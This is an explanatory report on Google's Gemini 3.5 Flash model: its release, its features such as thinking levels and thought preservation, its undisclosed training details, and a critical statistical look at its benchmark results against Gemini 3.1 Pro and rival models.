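# Gemini 3.5 Flash, its capabilities, benchmarks and rollout as Google's default model

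## What is Gemini 3.5 Flash?

Gemini 3.5 Flash is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that Google released on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. The same day, Google made it the default model, used unless the user chooses another, in two products with very large audiences: the Gemini app, which is Google's chatbot, and AI Mode, the part of Google Search where a Gemini model writes the answer and takes follow-up questions. Developers could also build on the model through the Gemini API, which lets other software send requests to Google's models, until 8 October 2026, when Google deprecated the model in favour of Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google, 2026).

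Google claimed in its launch post, *Gemini 3.5*, that the model outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro, from its more expensive Pro line, on hard tests of coding and agent work (using tools to pursue a goal over many steps), and produced output four times faster than other frontier models. It also claimed that the model could help greatly shorten jobs that used to take a developer days or an auditor weeks, often at less than half the cost of rival frontier models.

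### Flash, Pro and the model's descent

Google sells its Gemini models in tiers. Pro models are larger and more capable, Flash models are faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite models are cheaper still. The number marks the generation, so 3.5 Flash is newer than 3.1 Pro but from a lower tier. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* recommends Pro for the initial plan, difficult code and critical decisions; Flash as the "workhorse" that carries out the steps and calls the tools; and Flash-Lite for sorting and tagging in bulk. The guide describes 3.5 Flash's agentic capabilities as "near-Pro", a more modest claim than the launch post makes.

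Flash started as a small, fast addition to the Gemini range. By May 2026 it had become the middle tier, closer to Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models than to its small Haiku ones, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), its model card (a short document that Google publishes with each model). It is not a slimmed-down Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had not yet released but promised for the following month. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) lists Gemini 3 Pro as the base of Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tune (a further training) of any earlier model, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025).

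Google built Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it chose for its headline comparison, directly on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. It is therefore on a separate branch of the same family and is not an ancestor of Gemini 3.5 Flash.

On launch day, the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) that the model had skipped the preview stage and gone straight to general availability, Google's term for a stable version that businesses can build on. Google had launched Gemini 3 Pro as a public preview on 18 November 2025 (Google Cloud, *Gemini 3 Pro*), and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro were still previews in May 2026.

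### A bug fix, step by step

Most of the terms used to describe the model come from work with agents, and a small example can explain them. Suppose an online shop's monthly sales report leaves out every order from the last day of the month. The fault is somewhere in the shop's code repository, the collection of files that makes up its software. A developer using an ordinary chatbot would have to find the right file, paste it in, copy out the suggested change and test it by hand.

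With an agent, the developer types one sentence asking for the fix. The sentence goes first to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its records and runs its steps. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of tools for searching, opening and editing files and running the tests. The model can only write text, so it cannot change the repository directly. To search for the words "monthly report", it writes a request in a fixed format, and the harness runs the search and returns the result. The model then requests a file, finds a date comparison that stops a day short, writes a correction and requests a test run. If a test fails, the harness returns the error message and the model tries again.

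A model working in this loop is an agent. If it hands part of the job, such as writing new tests, to another agent, that agent is a subagent. Google's own harness comes with Antigravity, its platform for developing software with agents, where several of the launch post's demonstrations ran.

Everything that passes between the harness and the model is measured in tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. Developers pay by the token. The developer's one sentence might be a dozen tokens, and a long source file many thousands. The output can be much longer than the input. When Willison asked 3.5 Flash to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, in an image format that consists of code, the request took 11 tokens and the response 14,403.

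The request, the tool list, each opened file, the error messages and the model's own replies all have to fit into the context window, which is the most a model can take in at once. A job that involves reading hundreds of files may exceed this limit, unlike fixing one wrong date comparison, and the harness then has to drop or summarise something.

### What went in and what came out

Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted text, images, audio, video and PDF files, and produced only text. It had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens and could produce up to 65,536 tokens in a single response, according to its page in Google's developer documentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same limits.

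According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, one prompt could hold up to 3,000 images, about 8.4 hours of audio, or a video of about 45 minutes with sound. These size limits don't show how reliably the model found a detail in 8.4 hours of audio.

The model could not generate images or speech. Developers who needed image segmentation (marking out the exact area of each object in a picture) had to stay with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Computer use, in which a model operates a screen by clicking and typing, was not available to developers at launch, although Google had already published a test score for it. Google added it as a preview on 24 June 2026, according to the copy of its changelog in Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026).

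The model's knowledge cutoff was January 2025, sixteen months before its release and the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. If the shop developer's repository depends on a library that changed in the summer of 2025, the model could account for the change only if it was evident in the files or the model looked it up. Google advised connecting the model to Google Search for recent information.

### Thinking levels

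Gemini 3.5 Flash is a reasoning model, which means it can write out intermediate working before it answers. Developers pay the same rate for these thinking tokens as for output. The thinking level setting controls how much of this working the model does. Google's main developer guide, *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, describes four levels and gives medium as the default.

| Level | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's recommended use on 3.5 Flash |
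|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Available | Available | Not available | Chat, quick facts, simple tool calls |
| Low | Available | Available | Available | Code and agent tasks with fewer steps, some analysis and writing |
| Medium | Default | Available | Available | Most tasks, including complex code |
| High | Available | Default | Default | Hard mathematics, complex reasoning, the most difficult code and agent tasks |

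The amount of reasoning can vary within a level. Even at minimal, the model might reason a little on a complex task, and at high, the amount depends on the problem. Earlier Gemini models let developers set a number of thinking tokens instead. One of Google's two guides describes that older setting as still supported for old code, but the other describes it as no longer supported.

The level affected the model's behavior as well as its response time. At higher levels, it tended to call more tools, explore and check its work. Google suggested that developers who found this excessive first try a lower level and, if that didn't help, add an instruction limiting the model to a set number of tool calls.

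The default level had been high on Gemini 3 Flash, so developers who moved to 3.5 Flash and kept the default got a lower level than before. The article in The Batch attributes the model's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract puzzles, and GDPval-AA, which tests office tasks, to the high setting. Both figures match the ones in Google's model card, so at least some of the advertised performance came from a level that developers had to switch on.

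Medium was not the default level everywhere. Google later made low the recommended level in Antigravity after internal tests in which low used about 45% fewer tokens than medium, according to The Technology Express' *Google Adds Efficient Gemini 3.5 Flash Mode*. Google's developer guides don't give a level for the Gemini app or AI Mode, where most people would have used the model.

### Thought preservation

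With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model's reasoning from earlier turns stayed in the context, which Google calls thought preservation. Google's service used to clear that reasoning before passing the conversation back to the model. Suppose the shop's developer reports, after the first bug is fixed, that the yearly report has the same fault. While tracing the first bug, the model had worked out that the shop records orders in one time zone and reports them in another, but this may appear only in its thinking. If that thinking were cleared, the model might have to work out the time zones again.

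The API sends the developer's software thought signatures, which are encrypted representations of the model's reasoning, and the software returns them unaltered with the rest of the conversation. Google's newer Interactions API already preserved thoughts and handled this exchange automatically. The change came in the older GenerateContent API, where a program had to send back the complete history, though Google's own software development kits did this for developers. Google Cloud advised developers to include either the full record of earlier turns or none of it, because a partial record could make the model perform worse.

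According to Google, thought preservation improved results on multi-step work such as repeated debugging, but neither developer guide gives a measurement of the gain. Google also notes that the reasoning carried forward can increase token use. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, already had a similar feature.

### What Google did not disclose

Google published very little about how it made Gemini 3.5 Flash. For both architecture and training data, its model card refers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, which refers to the November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro.

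The final description is a general one of Gemini 3 Pro, a sparse mixture-of-experts model. Such a network has many specialised parts, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The computation per token therefore depends on the size of the experts in use rather than the whole model, which helps when a model has to be quick and cheap to run. Google DeepMind disclosed neither the total size nor the size of the part used for each token. It listed broad categories of training data: public web documents, code, images, audio, video, licensed material, data from users of Google's products and text generated by other AI models. Further training used examples of multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

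Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on every test in Google DeepMind's model card, sometimes by a wide margin, but the card doesn't explain what Google changed to get those results. The phrase "based on" is also undefined. It could mean anything from a further round of training to a new network that learned from the old one's output.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is a single document for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and names 3.5 Flash as one of the models. It confirms that Google trains on users' chats with the Gemini apps and that it used Gemini 3 models to generate training data. In the section for listing large public datasets, Google wrote only that they cover sectors such as education,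 government, law and research.

In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group that grades these summaries, gave Google's a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness. These grades are mediocre but no worse than those for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab more specifically criticizes the use of one document for a whole model family because it hides which data went into which model. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family, and these often differed in important ways.

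Google has explained why it withheld information about an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In answers published in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, the company argued that disclosing the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and the computing power used would help competitors work out its methods, and that details of the data would help attackers tamper with it. The commercial worry is easy to believe, but the security argument seems a weaker reason to withhold even the names of public datasets, since a few smaller developers earned top marks from AIAL for openness.

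LayerLens, a company that sells model evaluations, says in its blog post *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that the model has 1.2 trillion parameters. Google's published documents don't give a parameter count, so this figure is best treated as a rumour.

Without a parameter count, outsiders cannot tell whether 3.5 Flash is smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google put it in a cheaper tier, so if it beats 3.1 Pro, it beats a more expensive model but not necessarily a larger one. Outsiders also cannot separate the possible causes of its improvement on Gemini 3 Flash, which include a larger network, better data, more training on coding tasks and more thinking per question. Nor can they tell how much of its speed comes from the model's design and how much from Google's chips and the way Google runs the model.

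Because Google gives little detail about the training data, nobody outside the company can check whether it included a benchmark's questions or close copies of them. If it did, a high score might partly reflect memorisation. The risk is smaller when a benchmark's organisers withhold the questions. For ARC-AGI-2, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports results that the ARC Prize organisation verified on a "semi-private" set of puzzles.

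## Does it beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at coding and agent work?

In its launch post, Google called 3.5 Flash its "strongest agentic and coding model yet". To support its claim that the model beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, it cited Terminal-Bench 2.1, GDPval-AA and MCP Atlas. Google DeepMind's model card has results for seven coding and agent tests. Six have scores for both models, and 3.5 Flash led on all six, though by very different margins.

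| Test (scores as of May 2026) | Kind of work | 3.5 Flash | 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Jobs in a command-line terminal | 76.2% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 78.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to large codebases | 55.1% | 54.2% | 64.3% | 58.6% |
| MCP Atlas | Requests that need several tools | 83.6% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 75.3% |
| Toolathlon | General tool use | 56.5% | No score | No score | 55.6% |
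| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer screen | 78.4% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| Finance Agent v2 | Research in company filings | 57.9% | 43.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% |
| GDPval-AA | Office and professional tasks | 1656 Elo | 1314 Elo | 1753 Elo | 1769 Elo |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI at the time.

Google produced only some of these scores itself. According to Google DeepMind's methodology document, the scores for MCP Atlas, Finance Agent v2 and GDPval-AA came from leaderboards that outside firms maintain, and the academics behind Toolathlon ran the Gemini models on it. Google ran its own models five times each on SWE-Bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified and averaged the results. For Terminal-Bench, Google tested 3.5 Flash but took 3.1 Pro's score from the public leaderboard. For rival models, Google generally used the scores their developers reported,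 at the highest reasoning setting available.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can finish a job by typing commands into a terminal. Each of its 89 tasks has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, automatic tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). In an example from *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), by the testing firm Vals AI, the agent has to train a text classifier on a folder of Yelp reviews, keep it under 150 MB, and reach at least 62% accuracy on reviews it hasn't seen. An agent must pass all of a task's tests to get any credit for it.

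Both Gemini scores come from runs in Terminus 2, the benchmark's standard harness. The 5.9-point lead amounts to only about five of the 89 tasks.

The standard error roughly estimates how far a score might be off because the test has a limited number of tasks. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which comes to 4.5 points for 3.5 Flash and 4.8 for 3.1 Pro. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(4.5² + 4.8²), or about 6.6 points. A gap normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as clear, and this one is slightly smaller than its standard error.

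The calculation somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the lead. Both models faced the same 89 tasks, so an unusually hard selection would have hurt both of them, and repeated runs average out some of the luck. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard lists a margin of error of only ±2.9 points for 3.1 Pro. That is too narrow to account for the choice of tasks, so it presumably covers variation between runs. By that measure the lead looks more solid, but only on these 89 tasks.

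Separate measurements of 3.1 Pro differ by nearly as much as the lead Google reports for 3.5 Flash over it. *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page by Snorkel AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI, lists 3.1 Pro in the Terminus 2 harness at 65.6% on its leaderboard and 70.7% in a comparison table.

The best check on Google's result comes from Vals AI, an outside evaluator that tested both models in the same way with Terminus 2. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 74.16% and 3.1 Pro scored 70.79%. Google also found 3.5 Flash ahead, but the gap in Vals AI's test is smaller, equivalent to three tasks.

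The two models tied at 67.42% on the previous version of the test, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), though 3.5 Flash used ten times as many tokens. The tie deserves less weight than the later result because version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Snorkel AI says some of the old tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or computing power for a correct solution to finish, and some had instructions that didn't match their tests. Based on all these runs, 3.5 Flash was probably a little better at terminal work than 3.1 Pro.

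### SWE-Bench Pro

The tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) are closer to the ordinary work of a software developer. They come from pairs of consecutive saved versions of real codebases in which the later version fixed a problem or added a feature. The agent receives the earlier version, a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the new code must use. It then has to write the change itself.

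To count as correct, the change must pass both the tests that failed on the old code and the tests that already passed, so a fix that breaks something else fails. The human-written solutions average 107 lines across about four files. Deng and colleagues excluded changes as small as the fix for the online shop's date bug.

Google used the public part of the benchmark, which has 731 tasks from 11 repositories. 3.5 Flash scored 55.1% and 3.1 Pro scored 54.2%, a difference of about seven tasks. The standard error of that difference is 2.6 points, nearly three times the gap, so the two models are tied on this benchmark.

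The result looks even less impressive beside that of a smaller Google model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* gives Flash-Lite a score of 54.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, the same as 3.1 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Flash-Lite scored only 54.0%, some 16 points behind 3.1 Pro. SWE-Bench Pro seems to have become poor at distinguishing Google's models. It is also possible, but seems less likely, that Flash-Lite really was as good as a Pro model at changing large codebases and much worse in a terminal.

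Scores on public code may also overstate how well a model handles private code. When Deng and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in September 2025, it solved 41.8% of the public tasks but only 15.7% of a separate set from startups' private codebases. Private code may be harder, or models may benefit from having seen public code in training. Deng and colleagues tried to limit that benefit by choosing public repositories whose licences discourage companies from training on them. Google doesn't name its training datasets, so outsiders can't tell whether this worked for its models.

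### Why the harness matters

Google ran both Gemini models on SWE-Bench Pro in an internal version of Antigravity, so the comparison between them is reasonably fair, unless Google tuned the harness to suit its newer model. But nobody outside Google can repeat the run, and the scores for Claude and GPT-5.5 came from their own developers' set-ups.

Those set-ups can differ in ways that affect the score. Deng and colleagues ran every model in one harness, SWE-Agent, with a limit of 50 turns. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on another lab's model, describes a run in Mini-SWE-Agent. That lab also changed the official test environment, because agents could otherwise find the correct solution in the repository's history.

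The choice of harness can easily change scores by more than the gaps in Google's table. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% in Terminus 2 and 83.4% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding harness. Google's older Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in Google's own harness, with 66.3% in Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus 2. Snorkel AI reports an even larger difference for GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 66.1% in Codex CLI and 36.9% in Terminus 2.

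Scores can differ widely even when the harness has the same name. Vals AI also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, where it scored 57.30%, about 26 points below the figure on the official leaderboard. Whatever the cause, a gap of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is better when different companies tested the models in different harnesses.

A low score can result from a faulty harness. LayerLens recorded a score of 0.00% for 3.5 Flash on SWE-bench Lite, another coding test, and attributed it to a harness that had not run properly. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a study of coding agents, left out its results for Gemini 3.6 Flash in Anthropic's Claude Code because the connection between the two did not support Gemini's thought signatures, which could have lowered the score.

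### MCP Atlas and Toolathlon

MCP Atlas is better evidence for Google, partly because Google didn't run it. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. The benchmark comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. It has 1,000 tasks and 220 tools, from web search and maps to databases and code repositories.

In one example, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman about controls on online advertising. The user also asks when their own most engaging ad campaign of 2015–2023 started, and whether it was national or international. The request doesn't name any tools, so the agent has to work out that the paper and the campaign records are in different places, search both, and combine the results. It also has to notice that three campaigns tie for first place.

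Another AI model then marks the answer against a list of facts, giving each fact 1, 0.5 or 0. An answer passes if its average is at least 0.75. GLM 4.5, a Chinese model, found the paper but not the campaigns. It got two of the five facts, so it scored 0.4 and failed.

Scale AI tested both models at the high thinking level. 3.5 Flash passed 83.6% of the tasks (±2.3 points), and 3.1 Pro passed 78.2% (±2.5). The two ranges don't overlap, and the gap is about three times its standard error.

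The marking may be biased, because the main judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) checked for this on 20 earlier models by having GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same answers. The choice of judge changed a model's score by 2.1 to 4.6 points but left the ranking mostly unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash's lead of 5.4 points is larger than any of those shifts. A bias towards Gemini's style of answer would also have helped both models in the comparison.

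The paper contains a possible explanation for the lead. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common failure was stopping before it had gathered everything the user asked for. This accounted for 42.8% of its diagnosed failures, against 14.1% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash may have kept its predecessor's persistence and made fewer other mistakes, but this is a guess, as Bandi and colleagues did not test it.

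Google's table makes the lead over rivals look safer than it was. The closest rival listed is Claude Opus 4.7, 4.5 points behind, but Google left out Meta's Muse Spark, which scored 82.2% on the same leaderboard and was well within the margin of error.

Toolathlon has no score for 3.1 Pro, so it can't help settle the comparison. The test has 108 tasks and uses scripts to check the final state of real software. 3.5 Flash scored 56.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6%, a difference of one task. The 7-point improvement over Gemini 3 Flash is more interesting, but even that is uncertain on a test of this size.

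### OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld-Verified tests how well a model uses an ordinary desktop computer. Google ran its models on a standard high-definition screen, allowed at most 100 steps per task, and counted one attempt per run.

3.5 Flash scored 78.4% and 3.1 Pro 76.2%. A 2.2-point lead would reach twice its standard error only if the test had at least about 2,900 tasks, nearly three times as many as MCP Atlas, the largest test in the group. Running the same tasks five times reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but doesn't add tasks to the sample. The lead may be real, but the published scores aren't enough to establish it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were both within half a point of 3.5 Flash, so the three were effectively level on this test.

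### Finance Agent v2

The lead on financial research is much larger. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) describes a test of the work that junior analysts do with company filings. For one question, the agent must compare how efficiently Home Depot and Lowe's managed their inventory in 2024 and calculate the difference in how many days goods sat unsold. For others, it must rank banks by spare capital or judge whether one company could afford to buy another.

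The agent has two hours and six tools, including a search of US securities filings and a calculator. Three models from different companies mark each answer against a list of weighted checks. Some checks, such as one for a key figure, are "dealbreakers", and an answer that fails one gets zero. Vals AI runs every model three times on 450 questions that it keeps private, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers.

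3.5 Flash scored 57.9% and 3.1 Pro 43.0%. The 14.9-point gap is more than four times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. 3.5 Flash was also 6 points ahead of GPT-5.5 and still ranked first on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 had 56.3%.

The model ranked first but could not reliably do the job unaided. When an answer had to pass every check to count, no model got more than 46% of the questions right. On financial modelling, which includes valuing a company from its projected cash flows, the best score in June was in the low twenties.

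### GDPval-AA and what the Elo ratings mean

GDPval-AA covers a wider range of office and professional work. The testing firm Artificial Analysis adapted it from a set of tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the agent plays the role of a touring band's sound technician. The agent has to produce a one-page stage plan as a PDF, with every microphone, amplifier and monitor in the right place and numbered lists of the inputs and outputs.

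There is no single correct stage plan, so the test uses comparisons. A judge sees two models' work on the same task without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one or declares a tie. A formula turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the usual scale, the expected share of wins for model A against model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

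where a tie counts as half a win. 3.5 Flash had 1656 and 3.1 Pro 1314, a gap of 342 points. If Artificial Analysis used this scale, 3.5 Flash would win about 88% of its comparisons with 3.1 Pro. It would win only about 34% against GPT-5.5, 36% against Claude Opus 4.7, and 47% against Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had 1676.

The test has 220 tasks and each model attempts them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In the version used in late 2026, the leading models' ratings have margins of error of about 20 points either way. If the margins were similar in May, the lead over 3.1 Pro far exceeded them, as did the deficits against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The difference from Sonnet 4.6 was too small to matter. The newer version uses a different scale, so 1656 can't be compared with the ratings on the current leaderboard.

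AI models also judge the results here. Artificial Analysis originally used Gemini 3 Pro alone and has since switched to a panel. A Google judge might conceivably have been biased towards Google's models, but that would be unlikely to explain such a wide margin between two Gemini models.

3.5 Flash's two largest leads over 3.1 Pro were on Finance Agent v2 and GDPval-AA, where 3.1 Pro was unusually weak. Sonnet 4.6 had already beaten 3.1 Pro by 8 points on the first and 362 on the second. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding assistants on Java tasks, also found that 3.1 Pro could write good code but was unreliable at repeatedly calling tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. It ranked below the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. AgentLens did not include 3.5 Flash, but it suggests that Google chose a fairly easy model to beat at agent work, and that much of the improvement came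 from fixing a problem that competitors had already dealt with.

### Where Claude and GPT-5.5 stayed ahead

Google's comparison with its own Pro model is weak evidence of how Flash compares with other companies' models. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Flash on four of the seven tests: Terminal-Bench 2.1, SWE-Bench Pro, OSWorld-Verified and GDPval-AA. Only its lead on GDPval-AA is convincing, because its leads on Terminal-Bench and OSWorld-Verified were tiny and its 3.5-point lead on SWE-Bench Pro was less than 1.5 times the standard error of that lead.

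Opus 4.7 had a clearer advantage in coding. It beat 3.5 Flash by 9.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro, about three and a half times the standard error. The companies used different harnesses, which could explain part of the gap, but the difference in harnesses would need to have a large effect to explain all of it. On terminal tasks, Opus 4.7 trailed 3.5 Flash by more than 5 points, scoring 68.54% in Vals AI's run of Terminal-Bench 2.1.

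3.5 Flash beat GPT-5.5 by 8.3 points on MCP Atlas. Developers in May 2026 therefore had good reason to pick 3.5 Flash for work across many tools, Opus 4.7 for changes to a large codebase, and either Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 for polished documents.

### What other tests found

Several outsiders tested 3.5 Flash on work that Google's table doesn't cover. *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash evaluated across our benchmark suite* (2026), published by Vals AI on launch day, put the model about 8 points above 3.1 Pro on the Vals Index, the firm's combined score. On Vibe Code Bench, where a model has to build a working web application from nothing, 3.5 Flash scored 48.68%, 16 points more than 3.1 Pro, but placed only tenth. Vals AI used the high thinking level throughout.

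Gemini 3.1 Pro still led on Vals AI's tests of legal reasoning, mortgage tax and medical billing, and on two academic tests. It also scored 97.23% to 3.5 Flash's 93.89% in LayerLens's run of LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. LayerLens is a weaker source than the public leaderboards, but the result is plausible because programming puzzles depend mostly on reasoning, and Google's own table shows 3.1 Pro ahead on reasoning tests.

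An undated leaderboard from Princeton shows the two models almost level as agents. 3.5 Flash led by 79.2% to 76.2% on GAIA, a test of general assistance, and 3.1 Pro led by 82.1% to 80.8% on a simulated airline service desk from the benchmark τ-bench. 3.1 Pro behaved slightly more consistently when it repeated a task on both tests. 3.5 Flash was slightly more robust to disturbances such as reworded instructions.

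Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reports that the model ranked first on longer professional tasks, scoring 49.6%, again at the high thinking level. Mercor, which supplies experts and tests to AI companies, gives no score there for 3.1 Pro.

### How well the claim holds up

Google claimed that 3.5 Flash outperformed 3.1 Pro on benchmarks "like" the three it named, not on every test. Outside firms measured both models on two of those three, MCP Atlas and GDPval-AA, and found leads for 3.5 Flash far too large to be due to chance. Results on Finance Agent v2, which Google could have cited but didn't, support the claim just as strongly. 3.5 Flash was better than 3.1 Pro at work that involves finding information with tools and turning it into an answer or a document.

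The coding half of the claim is weaker. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only coding test among Google's three examples, and 3.5 Flash led it by three to five tasks. The two models tied on SWE-Bench Pro, 3.1 Pro won LiveCodeBench, and 3.5 Flash clearly won Vibe Code Bench. Overall, 3.5 Flash matches 3.1 Pro at coding and has a real advantage in building new applications, which is a good result for a model from a cheaper tier.

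"Strongest agentic and coding model yet" also implies a comparison with Google's other models. On Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, the older Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% with the Terminus 2 harness. That is higher than 3.1 Pro and only 1.8 points, or less than two tasks, below the score Google reports for 3.5 Flash. Google's table omits Gemini 3 Pro, even though it had the company's best previous result with that harness.

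## How good is it at reasoning, long documents, images and facts?

Outside coding and agent work, 3.5 Flash had mixed results against 3.1 Pro. In the scores Google DeepMind published in May 2026, it scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions), ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) and the shorter version of MRCR v2 (long prompts). It scored higher on CharXiv Reasoning (scientific charts), MMMU-Pro (academic questions about images) and Blueprint-Bench 2 (spatial reasoning).

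| Test (scores as of May 2026) | 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 40.2% | 33.7% | 44.4% | 46.9% | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 72.1% | 33.6% | 77.1% | 75.8% | 84.6% |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | 77.3% | 67.2% | 84.9% | 59.3% | 94.8% |
| MRCR v2, one million tokens | 26.6% | 22.1% | 26.3% | No score | No score |
| CharXiv Reasoning | 84.2% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
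| MMMU-Pro | 83.6% | 81.2% | 80.5% | 75.2% | 81.2% |
| Blueprint-Bench 2 | 33.6% | 0.0% | 26.5% | 24.5% | 36.2% |

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI built this test from 2,500 expert-vetted questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. One published question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Some questions are multiple choice and the rest need a short, exact answer. The model's response includes its reasoning, a final answer and a confidence level, but only the final answer counts.

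3.5 Flash scored 40.2% and 3.1 Pro 44.4%, a difference of about 105 questions. That is three times the standard error of the gap, so 3.1 Pro was clearly better here. Opus 4.7 scored higher still. GPT-5.5 led 3.5 Flash by 1.2 points, which is too small to show that it is better.

Google tested the Gemini models itself, but an outside result is close to its figure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) reports that 3.6 Flash scored 38%, three points below 3.5 Flash, which implies 41% for the older model. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 questions without images, so its score and Google's needn't match exactly.

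### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2 requires almost no knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of the dot inside it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square correct.

The semi-private set has 120 puzzles, so 3.1 Pro's five-point lead over 3.5 Flash is about six puzzles. The standard error of that gap is 5.6 points, so 3.5 Flash's loss here is much less certain than its loss on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.5's 12.5-point lead over 3.5 Flash is more than twice its standard error and is probably real.

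Gemini 3.5 Flash more than doubled Gemini 3 Flash's score, from 33.6% to 72.1%, the largest gain over the older model on any percentage score in Google's table. The newer model is much better at working out unfamiliar rules.

### What an eight-needle MRCR item asks

MRCR stands for multi-round coreference resolution, which means working out what a phrase refers to in a long conversation. The "needles" are the passages in that conversation that the model has to tell apart.

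Suppose a very long chat log contains hundreds of requests for short pieces of writing, such as poems about rain, essays about penguins and letters about taxes, each followed by the finished piece. Eight of the requests, scattered through the log, are for a poem about penguins, and each gets a different poem. Those eight poems are the needles. At the end, the user asks for an exact copy of the sixth.

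To answer, the model must distinguish the eight penguin poems from penguin essays and poems about other things, then copy the sixth word for word. The score depends on how closely the output matches that poem, so a perfect copy of the fifth earns little.

Google DeepMind ran every model on this test itself and published the dataset. The cumulative 128,000-token score averages results on prompts of up to that length. 3.5 Flash scored 77.3%, against 84.9% for both 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 94.8% for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.7 scored 59.3%, although it beat 3.5 Flash on many other tests. Google doesn't give a margin of error, but the 17.5-point gap between 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 would be unlikely to be due to chance on a test of any reasonable size.

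### What 26.6% means for a million-token window

At one million tokens, 3.5 Flash's score fell to 26.6%. This pointwise score covers only prompts of about that length. The 77.3% average includes shorter, easier prompts, which explains part of the drop, but the rest is still large.

3.5 Flash's score of 26.6% is poor, not much better than guessing among the eight poems. A model that could find all eight but had no idea of their order would pick the right one an eighth of the time. It would score roughly 12.5%, plus a little credit for wrong poems that shared some wording with the right one.

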